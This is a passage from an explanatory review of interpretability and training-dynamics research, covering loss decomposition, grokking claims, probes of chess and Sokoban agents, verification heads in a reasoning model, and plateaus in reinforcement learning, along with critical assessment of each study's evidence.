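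(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a small correction for curvature. For example, suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1.8 along another, and the weights move 0.1 along both. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.18. The token's own loss curve shows a fall of only 0.02.

Adding up the contributions over time gives one curve for each token and direction. The researchers drop directions along which the average loss rises, since these probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, they drop the tokens whose loss rises along it. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves and sets outliers aside. Tokens whose losses change at the same time along the same direction probably require the same skill to predict.

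### Finding carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with nine million weights to add three-digit numbers, and tracked 5,000 digits of its answers along 50 directions. Each digit has a position, from ones to thousands, and may need a carry from the previous column.

Clusters of the ordinary loss curves largely matched the digits' positions but did not separate out the carries, while POLCA found both. The table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster, excluding clusters where most of the carries go into the thousands column. It also gives the share of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

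| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Contributions of 50 individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Squared slopes along POLCA's directions | 66% | 28% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The 51% is close to chance, because 45% of random additions carry into the tens column and 49.5% into the hundreds. POLCA's 97% is for the best of many clusters along 50 directions, so it had more opportunities to score well than a single clustering of the loss. But the squared slopes used the same 50 directions and reached only 66%, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. The best cluster also contained 74% of the carries it could have included.

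Random directions do nearly as well as POLCA's at separating carries. The choice of directions matters mostly for the late breakthroughs, where the evidence is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the largest change in a curve's slope. Every curve has such a point, and their definition sets no minimum size for the change. As printed, the formula also picks out the point where a falling curve levels off, so a fall that began before step 1,000 could count as late.

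Most of the directions also come from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may favour late changes. The researchers say the breakthroughs are not directly tied to the step at which they found the direction. A stricter test would use surrogate curves without jumps.

Carrying is also one of the quiet features that Naidu and colleagues detected with probes before the loss dropped. POLCA shows that predictions for tokens that need a carry improved together, but not how the model represents the carry.

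### Grammar in a model of Wikipedia

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. This experiment had no list of skills to check the clusters against, so Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled them by grammar. They tagged each token and the three before it with parts of speech, and called a cluster's label simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of the cluster at any of these four positions. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre.

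One cluster contained line breaks at the end of a paragraph, and another contained commas after a parenthetical phrase. Movement along one direction improved predictions in one cluster and worsened them in another. One of these two clusters contained phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases that do something else, such as continue a list. Induction heads had a similar effect when they improved the prediction of "Dursleys" but worsened that of "Mrs Potter".

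For some of these clusters, the loss along their direction changed suddenly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Clusters made from the ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

These results are less secure than those for addition. The labels depend partly on judgement, and grouping tokens by learning curve might put grammatically similar tokens together for simple reasons, such as how often they occur. Comparing the clusters with groups of equally frequent tokens would help test this. One could also undo the movement along a direction and check whether the model gets worse mainly on the tokens in the corresponding cluster.

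POLCA also requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. The researchers expect that larger models will have fewer checkpoints and will need directions that take less compute to calculate, which would make the clusters harder to find. Since the directions come from the whole run, the method describes transitions after they have happened.

### A claim of grokking in pretraining

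In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025; earlier titled *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*), Li, Fan and Zhou studied OLMoE, a much larger model with seven billion weights, and described what they found as grokking. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and texts from four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss stayed below a threshold and close to its final value, and a test question as learned once the model almost always answered it correctly. They grouped training texts by when they were memorised and test questions by when they were learned, then matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups they show, test accuracy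 rose sharply well after the training loss had levelled off. The rise came at different times in different groups, so they call this local grokking.

The sharp rise in each group comes partly from the sorting. If questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably, each group's average accuracy has to jump at that checkpoint, even if its questions have nothing else in common. The delay between the two dates is more informative, but it depends on how the groups are matched and what counts as memorised.

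"Memorised" is also a much weaker condition here than in grokking. For the chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14%, whereas the addition network of Nanda and colleagues answered every training pair correctly with near certainty. OLMoE saw most texts only about once, and its loss on a text can level off before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

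The researchers also tested the model differently, using benchmark questions instead of held-out examples of the training task. Before testing, they briefly trained the model further to follow instructions. A delay could therefore occur without overfitting if answering questions takes more skill than predicting text.

### Measures from the routes between experts

To find out what changed after the loss levelled off, Li and colleagues recorded the route each text took through the model. In each layer, they listed the most heavily used experts until these accounted for 70% of the routing. They compared routes by edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a layer uses experts 3, 1 and 5 for one text and experts 3 and 5 for another, that layer adds one to the distance.

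At the start of training, nearly all texts took the same route. The routes moved apart as the model learned, then came closer together again after the texts met the criterion for memorisation. A short distance between routes can therefore mean either that the model has learned very little or that it has begun to share computations between similar texts. The distance between mathematics and code texts did not fall steadily, which is evidence against the idea that all routing simply became more uniform.

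The second measure, consistency, compares the experts that a text uses in neighbouring layers. The printed formula gives higher values to less consistent routes, while the reported results treat higher values as more consistent, so the sign appears to be reversed in one of them. These are the correlations with test accuracy:

| Domain | Route distance | Route consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
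|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Common sense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

The routing measures follow accuracy better than either loss does, and they can be computed from training texts alone. But Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The values of their rank correlations suggest that this left four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, any quantity that changes steadily will correlate strongly with a rising score.

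The correlations also compare routes and accuracy at the same checkpoint, so they don't show that the routes change first or predict later accuracy. The abstract of the earlier version said the measures can "predict" improvement, while the later one says they can "track and monitor" it, which fits the evidence better.

There is also no test of whether the changes in routing cause accuracy to rise. Li and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the error of a one-layer mixture of experts is smaller when the routing is simpler, but the proof assumes a fixed router, whereas their main finding concerns routes that change. One could test the link by training a model with a penalty on route distance and checking whether its accuracy rises earlier.

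### Nanda's caution

Nanda has warned against treating grokking as a model of how language models learn. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) presented an early version of the work on addition. In a later review of that post, Nanda called grokking a "fragile" state that appears only when the training settings and the amount of data are just right. It also requires many passes over the same data, which language models normally don't make.

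Nanda still thought that individual circuits in language models might form suddenly, but wanted much more evidence from real models. He suggested that a capability like true reasoning is probably a mixture of many circuits, each with its own transition, so a model would not grok it all at once.

This caution still holds after the OLMoE study. The study lacks the repeated training on a small dataset and the near-perfect fit that make grokking surprising, and its delays could come from some skills taking longer to learn than others. Its finding that groups of questions improve at different times fits Nanda's view that there are many separate transitions better than it fits a large-scale version of the addition run.

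POLCA supports that view more directly because it finds separate changes within a smooth loss, but only in models far smaller than OLMoE. Induction heads remain the best-tested example because researchers changed when the heads formed and saw the ability change with them. If reasoning depends on many such circuits, there may be no single jump to predict with a progress measure, and researchers would need to measure the circuits separately.

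## Looking inside networks trained to plan

Planning means finding a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. Planning tasks are well suited to looking for separate circuits because researchers can often name the parts of a plan in advance, such as the next square to cross or the number to reach. They have found such parts inside networks that play chess, play the box-pushing game Sokoban, and solve arithmetic puzzles. Most of this work examines only fully trained networks, but studies of a chess program and a Sokoban agent also followed the network through training.

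### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learns by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A separate search procedure uses both to look ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies what the network itself learns over a million training steps.

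The researchers looked for concepts that human players use. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions using separate terms for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins. For each concept, they trained new linear probes at every layer and checkpoint, always on the same positions from human games, so any rise in a probe's accuracy had to come from a change in the network.

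Probes for Stockfish's overall score did very badly at first. Their accuracy rose substantially only after step 16,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts began to rise around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. These timings may be rough, since most of the steps are successive doublings. If McGrath and colleagues probed only at those steps, a concept that seems to emerge at step 32,000 could have begun to form at any time after step 16,000.

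To see how the concepts relate to the network's own judgement, the researchers also used them to predict its estimate of the outcome, v. At each checkpoint, they fitted

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is the value of a concept in the position, each w is its weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material gained most of its weight between steps 10,000 and 30,000. King safety and threats followed from about step 32,000, which is also when probes began to read many of these concepts accurately. The probes therefore gave little or no early warning of a change in the network's judgement.

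Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, reached a similar view by comparing games between checkpoints before he saw the measurements. He judged that the network had a crude understanding of material at step 16,000 and a solid one at step 32,000.

The network's opening moves changed later and more abruptly. For about 25,000 steps, it gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then quickly adopted the standard ones, and 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, became established within 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The weight on material had begun to rise before this shift. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the changes came in this order because a sound opening brings no clear advantage until the network has learned roughly what the pieces are worth.

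The weight on material is the closest thing to a progress measure in these results, but the causal link is untested. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. They also expect the jump to come at a different point in training if the program updates the network that plays the training games more or less often. If so, one could vary the update rate and check whether material and openings shift together. A joint shift would still be weak evidence, since slower updates might delay everything the network learns.

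In the well-trained network, probes could read information about threats and differences in material much more easily from early layers than from later ones. A researcher who probed only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had lost a concept that its earlier layers still computed.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions in which to look for chess concepts that humans don't already have.

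### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate component for simulating the game.

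The agent's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. It updates this memory three times before each move. If researchers force the agent to stand still for five moves at the start, it gets 15 extra updates and solves more levels. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent uses these updates to plan.

They probed for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The correct labels come from what the agent goes on to do, so a successful probe decodes the agent's future actions.

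"Never" is the right label for most squares, so accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 for each of the five labels. A probe that always output "never" would score at most 0.2. For probes of the last layer, averaging the published scores for the separate labels gives about 0.85 for the agent's steps and 0.87 for the box pushes. Probes given only the same square of the actual board scored about 0.23 and 0.25. This comparison favours the agent because its memory of a square can include information from the rest of the board. Giving the board probe the eight surrounding squares too raised its score for the agent's steps to about 0.46, still far below 0.85.

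When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. The routes became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

The agent's results on specially designed levels support the idea that it is searching. In these levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking time when the corridor was two squares long, but three moves' worth when it was 14 squares long. A search that works backwards from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

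### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's "never" vector to the memory of squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they added random vectors of similar size:

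| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's path surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between vectors. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can drive the agent away from it. But similar interventions also improved the agent's play, which is harder to explain as a disturbance. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 corridor levels. Adding the right step or push to its plan let it solve some of them immediately.

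### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues also examined the agent during training, saving a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five moves of thinking time. How well the probes performed was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved, and both rose early in training.

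This shows that the plans and the benefit from thinking time developed in the same period, but not that the plans came first. The researchers plotted the two quantities against each other instead of against time, and any two abilities that improve early would be correlated. They write that the agent benefits reliably from thinking time only once the concepts are sufficiently well formed, which hints that the concepts came first. But that order could arise simply because solving a level requires the whole plan to be right, as with the ten-token answer.

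The probe's labels also depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training, a problem the AlphaZero probes avoid. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so even a perfect probe could not predict its route. Part of the rise in the probe score may therefore come from the agent becoming more predictable. Comparing each checkpoint's score with that of a probe on the raw board would remove some of this effect.

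A more direct measure of planning is how much the plan improves during thinking time. Bush and colleagues measured this as the probe's score after the last of the 15 extra updates minus its score after the first. This improvement also appeared early in training, and the checkpoints where it was large also solved more levels with extra time. But the interventions that changed the agent's route were all done on the fully trained agent, so there is no evidence that early checkpoints already acted on their plans.

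### Checking an answer in Countdown

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, usually after reinforcement learning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 28 from 20, 14 and 40 with 40 × 14 / 20. The team started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion weights, and rewarded correct answers and the right format.

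The trained model writes one attempt after another and marks each as "this works" or as "not" the target. Because this format is regular, Lee and colleagues could examine the activations just before each verdict. Linear probes distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. In their examples, adding the probe's direction to the activations made the model mark wrong attempts as correct.

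The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce the verdict. The target number is in the prompt, so the model could check an attempt by comparing it with the target. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct. Most were in the first half of the model. In later layers, the researchers found units whose outputs raise the probability of words such as "success" or "failed".

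Lee and colleagues took 300 problems that the model had originally solved and checked correctly, and switched off some of its parts whenever it was about to give a verdict. Without the 33 heads, the model almost always failed to mark a correct answer as correct and kept generating attempts. Switching off only three of them, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. Random sets of heads of the same size served as controls. Switching off the three heads also left most of the later "success" units nearly inactive.

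Lee and colleagues found that switching off only the "success" units had a weaker effect than switching off the "failure" units as well. This is because an inactive unit in this model still has a small negative output, which in a "failure" unit pushes the model slightly towards "success".

The result for the three heads is nearly perfect partly because of how the researchers chose them. They ranked the model's heads by how strongly each should activate the "success" units, then removed them one at a time until the model failed every check. Other rankings gave different sets of up to 17 heads, but all of them included the same head in layer 17. Lee and colleagues describe the three heads as a critical part of a possibly larger circuit. Their result also covers only tasks where the prompt contains the answer to check against.

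Lee and colleagues tested the model from before reinforcement learning, but no checkpoints during it. The original model could also solve Countdown in the same format when given five worked examples in the prompt. Switching off the 33 heads again disrupted its checking in nearly every case, if we count cases where it first rejected a correct answer and then accepted it. Switching off the three heads had a smaller effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

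That is plausible, but they chose the three heads using the trained model, so one would expect the heads to matter more in that model. The original model also needed worked examples, which may have changed how it checked its answers. Two points in time can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. If the mechanism existed from the start, a measure of the model's ability to check an answer might already be high at step zero, even if a measure of its reliance on the three heads rose later.

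A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. When Lee and colleagues switched off hundreds of its attention heads, it usually rejected the correct answer at first but then corrected itself, so it may have other ways of checking answers.

### Plans that language models don't write down

Language models may also plan without writing out any steps. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compare finished models of different sizes from the Qwen-3 family. They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

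In the simplest test, models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over the more common "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed. The models with four and eight billion weights also had such features, although they often chose the wrong article. Far fewer of the features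 were active when these models failed than when they succeeded.

This resembles hidden progress, in that part of the mechanism is present before the model performs well. But the comparison is between separate, fully trained models. The four-billion-weight model is not an early checkpoint of the larger one, which may have learned its features in a different order or all at once. Finding out would require looking for those features in checkpoints of a single model.

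The models planned less when they wrote rhyming couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models seemed to carry the rhyme forward without building the line around it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of fully trained models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Their advantage over probes at the next position grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

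They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). It had almost no effect in the other models, which continued to rely on the activations at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from that word to the line break. Replacing only one to three heads had almost no effect.

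In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the probe thus found information at the line break that the models hardly used there. If the same happened during training, the probe's score could rise steadily without any plan forming at that position. The result for three heads also shows that ablating parts one at a time can miss a mechanism spread across several of them.

### Turning a component into a progress measure

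None of these studies shows that a component of planning grows during a plateau and causes a later jump. McGrath and colleagues and Bush and colleagues measured concepts at many checkpoints but did not intervene at the early ones. Lee and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui intervened but did not follow a model through training. The Countdown heads illustrate what a study would need in order to track a model through training and also intervene on it.

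Researchers would have to choose which component to track before looking at the new run. This may be easier than in modular addition, where the key frequencies differ from run to run. Every reinforcement-learning run that starts from Qwen2.5-3B begins with the same attention heads, so researchers could choose heads in one run and track them in another. It is not known whether a second run would come to rely on the same three heads, so it would be safer to track all 33 as well.

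The next requirement is a score that one can compute at every checkpoint. The model's own attempts change during training, so each checkpoint should judge the same set of written attempts, with the same worked examples in the prompt. For each attempt, let

L = log(probability of "this" / probability of "not").

The effect of the heads is L in the intact model minus L with the heads switched off, where L is the natural log of the probability of "this" divided by the probability of "not". If the intact model gives "this" a probability of 0.98 and "not" 0.02, L is 3.9. If switching off the heads makes the two equally likely, L falls to zero and the effect is 3.9. The score would be the average effect on correct attempts minus the average effect on incorrect ones, so that heads which always favour "this" don't count as checking. It could rise gradually while the verdicts stayed the same.

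Finally, one would need to ablate the heads before the jump. Switching them off briefly would show only that the model already uses them, so one would copy the run during the plateau, keep the heads switched off in the copy, and continue training both. If the heads matter, the copy should improve later than the original run or not at all, while copies with random heads switched off should improve at about the same time as the original. If the copy without the heads also improved at that time, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might have moved the checking to other heads.

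The Sokoban agent may be easier to start with, since it is much smaller and Bush and colleagues have already saved 50 early checkpoints. They could repeat their route-changing interventions at each checkpoint to see whether the agent starts to follow altered plans before it benefits from thinking time.

Either test also needs a training run with a plateau and a jump. AlphaZero's opening moves had both, but Lee and colleagues compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which can't show whether its ability to solve Countdown developed suddenly.

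## What is measured while reasoning models are trained

Some language models plateau and then suddenly improve during reinforcement learning, and a progress measure could be used to help explain this pattern. Researchers have tracked several quantities during such training, some inside the model and some in the reasoning it writes out.

### Learning from groups of attempts

Training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a puzzle with a list of test cases. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward doesn't identify which step went wrong.

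A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the rollouts for the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G,

where R_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and A_i is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some versions also divide by the spread of rewards in the group.

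Suppose two rollouts out of 16 succeed. The average reward is 0.125, so each success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. The last column of the table shows how many groups with a success to expect in a training step that uses 48 problems:

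| Success rate per rollout | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts | Groups with a success, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 10% | 81% | 39 |

A model whose success rate rises from 0.01% to 1% gets about 90 times as many useful groups, but on an ordinary plot the rate still looks stuck at zero.

Each improvement also speeds up the next one. In a simple model, a single number θ represents skill, and the success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average update then raises θ at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to zero. A model that improves from 0.1% to 90% spends 88% of the training time below 1%, and less than 3% between 10% and 90%. While p is small, it roughly follows dp/dt = p², the same equation that the weights follow in the three-block parity network of Barak and colleagues.

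The logarithm of the success rate would therefore be a simple early measure, since it rises as much between 0.01% and 1% as between 1% and 100%. But low success rates take many rollouts to estimate. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 rollouts to see ten successes. Pooling rollouts from neighbouring training steps would give a larger sample, but would make the timing of changes less precise.

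### Gaps between easy and hard problems

A plateau can also come from the choice of training problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) for a task in which the model applies a list of L operations, such as permutations, one after another, and the reward depends only on the final result. Their one-layer transformer has a fixed component that performs any single operation perfectly, so it only has to learn which operation comes next.

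With a pass-or-fail reward, this model can learn short problems, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Supervised training on the intermediate steps still works beyond that length.

If the training set mixes problems of several lengths, how steadily the model learns depends on the ratio between one length and the next. When the ratio is small, the shorter problems still provide a useful gradient while the longer ones become learnable, so progress is steady. When it is large, the model plateaus before abruptly learning the longer problems.

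As a rough illustration, suppose a model solves half of all five-step problems and gets each step right independently. It would then solve a quarter of ten-step problems and 0.1% of 50-step ones. If its success rate on five-step problems rose to 95%, it would still solve only 0.6% of 500-step problems. At that rate, 44% of groups of 16 attempts at five-step problems would contain no failures, so the easy problems would contribute less and less to training.

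In this example, testing the model on 50-step problems without training on them would reveal the hidden progress. Its success rate on them would rise from 0.1% to 60% while its success rate on 500-step problems stayed below 1%.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were closely spaced, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When the gaps were large, performance on the longer numbers either stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved. Changing the mix of problems can therefore create or remove a plateau.

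### A late jump in training reward

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest jumps. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds factories that sort robots, each carrying a string of coloured tape. The model must write a factory as a short program, using parts that remove a colour from the front of the tape or add one at the end. The researchers invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so the models could not have seen either before.

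In the main experiment, the factory had to accept robots whose tape contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is an open model with four billion weights, and it solved no puzzle in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%.

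Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

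Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, so the plateau covered about 346,000 rollouts. Even if only 0.01% of them succeeded, that would be about 35 successes, so the plateau was probably not just the time before a first lucky success. Groups without a success don't affect the weights under this reward, so any hidden build-up must have come almost entirely from the few groups that contained one.

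Similar jumps occurred with a 14-billion-weight model from another family, Nemotron, and with a second type of Manufactoria puzzle. With the new puzzle type, the reward collapsed as training continued.

The researchers also trained the Qwen model to write programs that calculate where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. It could already solve some of these problems, so they used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. Its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. Afterwards, the model solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two complications it had seen only separately, such as a moving box and gravity. It solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as those where the ball's path repeats perfectly.

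Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but unlike in standard grokking, performance on the training problems also jumps late. The model has no memorised solution to replace, so a measure like excluded loss would not apply. The plateau is more like the one in sparse parity, which also occurs before the network has fitted anything.

### Partial credit as a progress measure

The share of test cases passed is arguably a progress measure. It changes gradually, it rose long before the jump, and the jump happened only after the model had trained on it. But it stopped rising hundreds of steps before the jump, so it could not be used to predict when the jump would come.

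The share of tests passed can also rise without a breakthrough following. On a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, it rose modestly but the model never solved one, possibly because crude programs earn partial credit. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the partial-credit stage with training on easier puzzles, followed by one of two other types of puzzle that were about equally difficult. The model learned the main puzzles almost perfectly after training on the type that required it to recognise patterns in the tape. It made little progress after training on the other type, which required it to treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers. Skill at matching patterns seems to have mattered more than general experience with the game. A probe for that skill might work better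 than partial credit, but the experiments did not include one.

Two other changes made the jump come sooner. One was reusing earlier successful rollouts, but this slowed the later climb. The other was also showing the model which tests it had failed, but this made training less stable. A good progress measure should advance earlier in both cases.

### The length and correctness of written reasoning

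Researchers can easily record the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) tracked the length and correctness of this text during reinforcement learning on programming, school mathematics and common-sense questions.

They describe four stages. At first the reasoning gets longer while accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy then starts to rise and peaks around the time the reasoning stops growing. Finally, the reasoning gets shorter while accuracy holds steady. After training, the models kept their performance even with reasoning switched off.

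Length alone can't show how far training has progressed, because it passes through the same values as it rises and falls. The evidence that it changes before accuracy does is also weak. Singh and colleagues plot length against accuracy rather than against time, and they took measurements every 50 steps in runs of 100 iterations. If a step is the same as an iteration, each run has only two or three measurements. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for one model, with seven billion weights in the description of the experiments and 23 billion in the results.

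As the answers became more accurate, less of the reasoning was correct. But Singh and colleagues counted reasoning as correct only if it included every step, so some of this fall may reflect the texts getting shorter.

They also found that once models' reasoning began to get shorter, the models got worse at tasks they weren't being trained on. They suggest using reasoning length to decide when to stop training. The finding is a correlation, and longer training could cause both changes.

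### The variety of planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at the content of the reasoning instead of its length. They separated planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from the calculations and other text. To find these phrases automatically, they collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

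They measured the variety of these phrases by their entropy,

H = −(f₁ log f₁ + f₂ log f₂ + …),

where f₁ is the first phrase's share of all planning phrases, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, four equally common phrases have an entropy of 2. If one phrase makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24. This differs from token entropy, a more common measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

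Wang, Xu and colleagues trained eight language and vision-language models, mainly on mathematics problems, and described two overlapping phases. The models first became more certain about calculations and other routine steps. Their planning phrases then became more varied, as their accuracy rose and their reasoning grew longer. In a Llama model, the variety of planning phrases fell before it rose, and some of the stronger models had little or no first phase. In one model, token entropy collapsed while the variety of phrases stayed high. Someone who tracked only token entropy might have concluded that the model had stopped trying new approaches.

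Variety rose alongside accuracy, so these results don't show that variety rises first. The researchers also describe a sustained improvement in accuracy rather than a plateau followed by a jump.

They did test an intervention, a training method called HICRA that gives planning phrases more weight. For a token in a planning phrase, it replaces the advantage A with A + 0.2|A|. In the earlier example with two successes out of 16, this raises the token's advantage from +0.875 to +1.05 in a successful attempt and from −0.125 to −0.10 in a failed one.

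Phrase variety was higher with HICRA, and so, usually, was accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% with HICRA and 24.9% without it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and 89.0% instead of 83.0% on the easier Math500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower with HICRA on AIME24 (8.3% instead of 8.9%) but higher on Math500 (54.8% instead of 53.0%).

These results don't show that greater variety causes higher accuracy. The ordinary advantages in the example add up to zero, but the HICRA ones add up to +0.7, so the method tends to make planning phrases more common whether or not they help. Accuracy might have risen because the models wrote more of these phrases, or because some updates were stronger. Giving the same bonus to an equal number of random tokens would help separate these explanations. A model can also write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat the old one, so a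 planning phrase doesn't prove that the model is planning.

### When written steps stop affecting the answer

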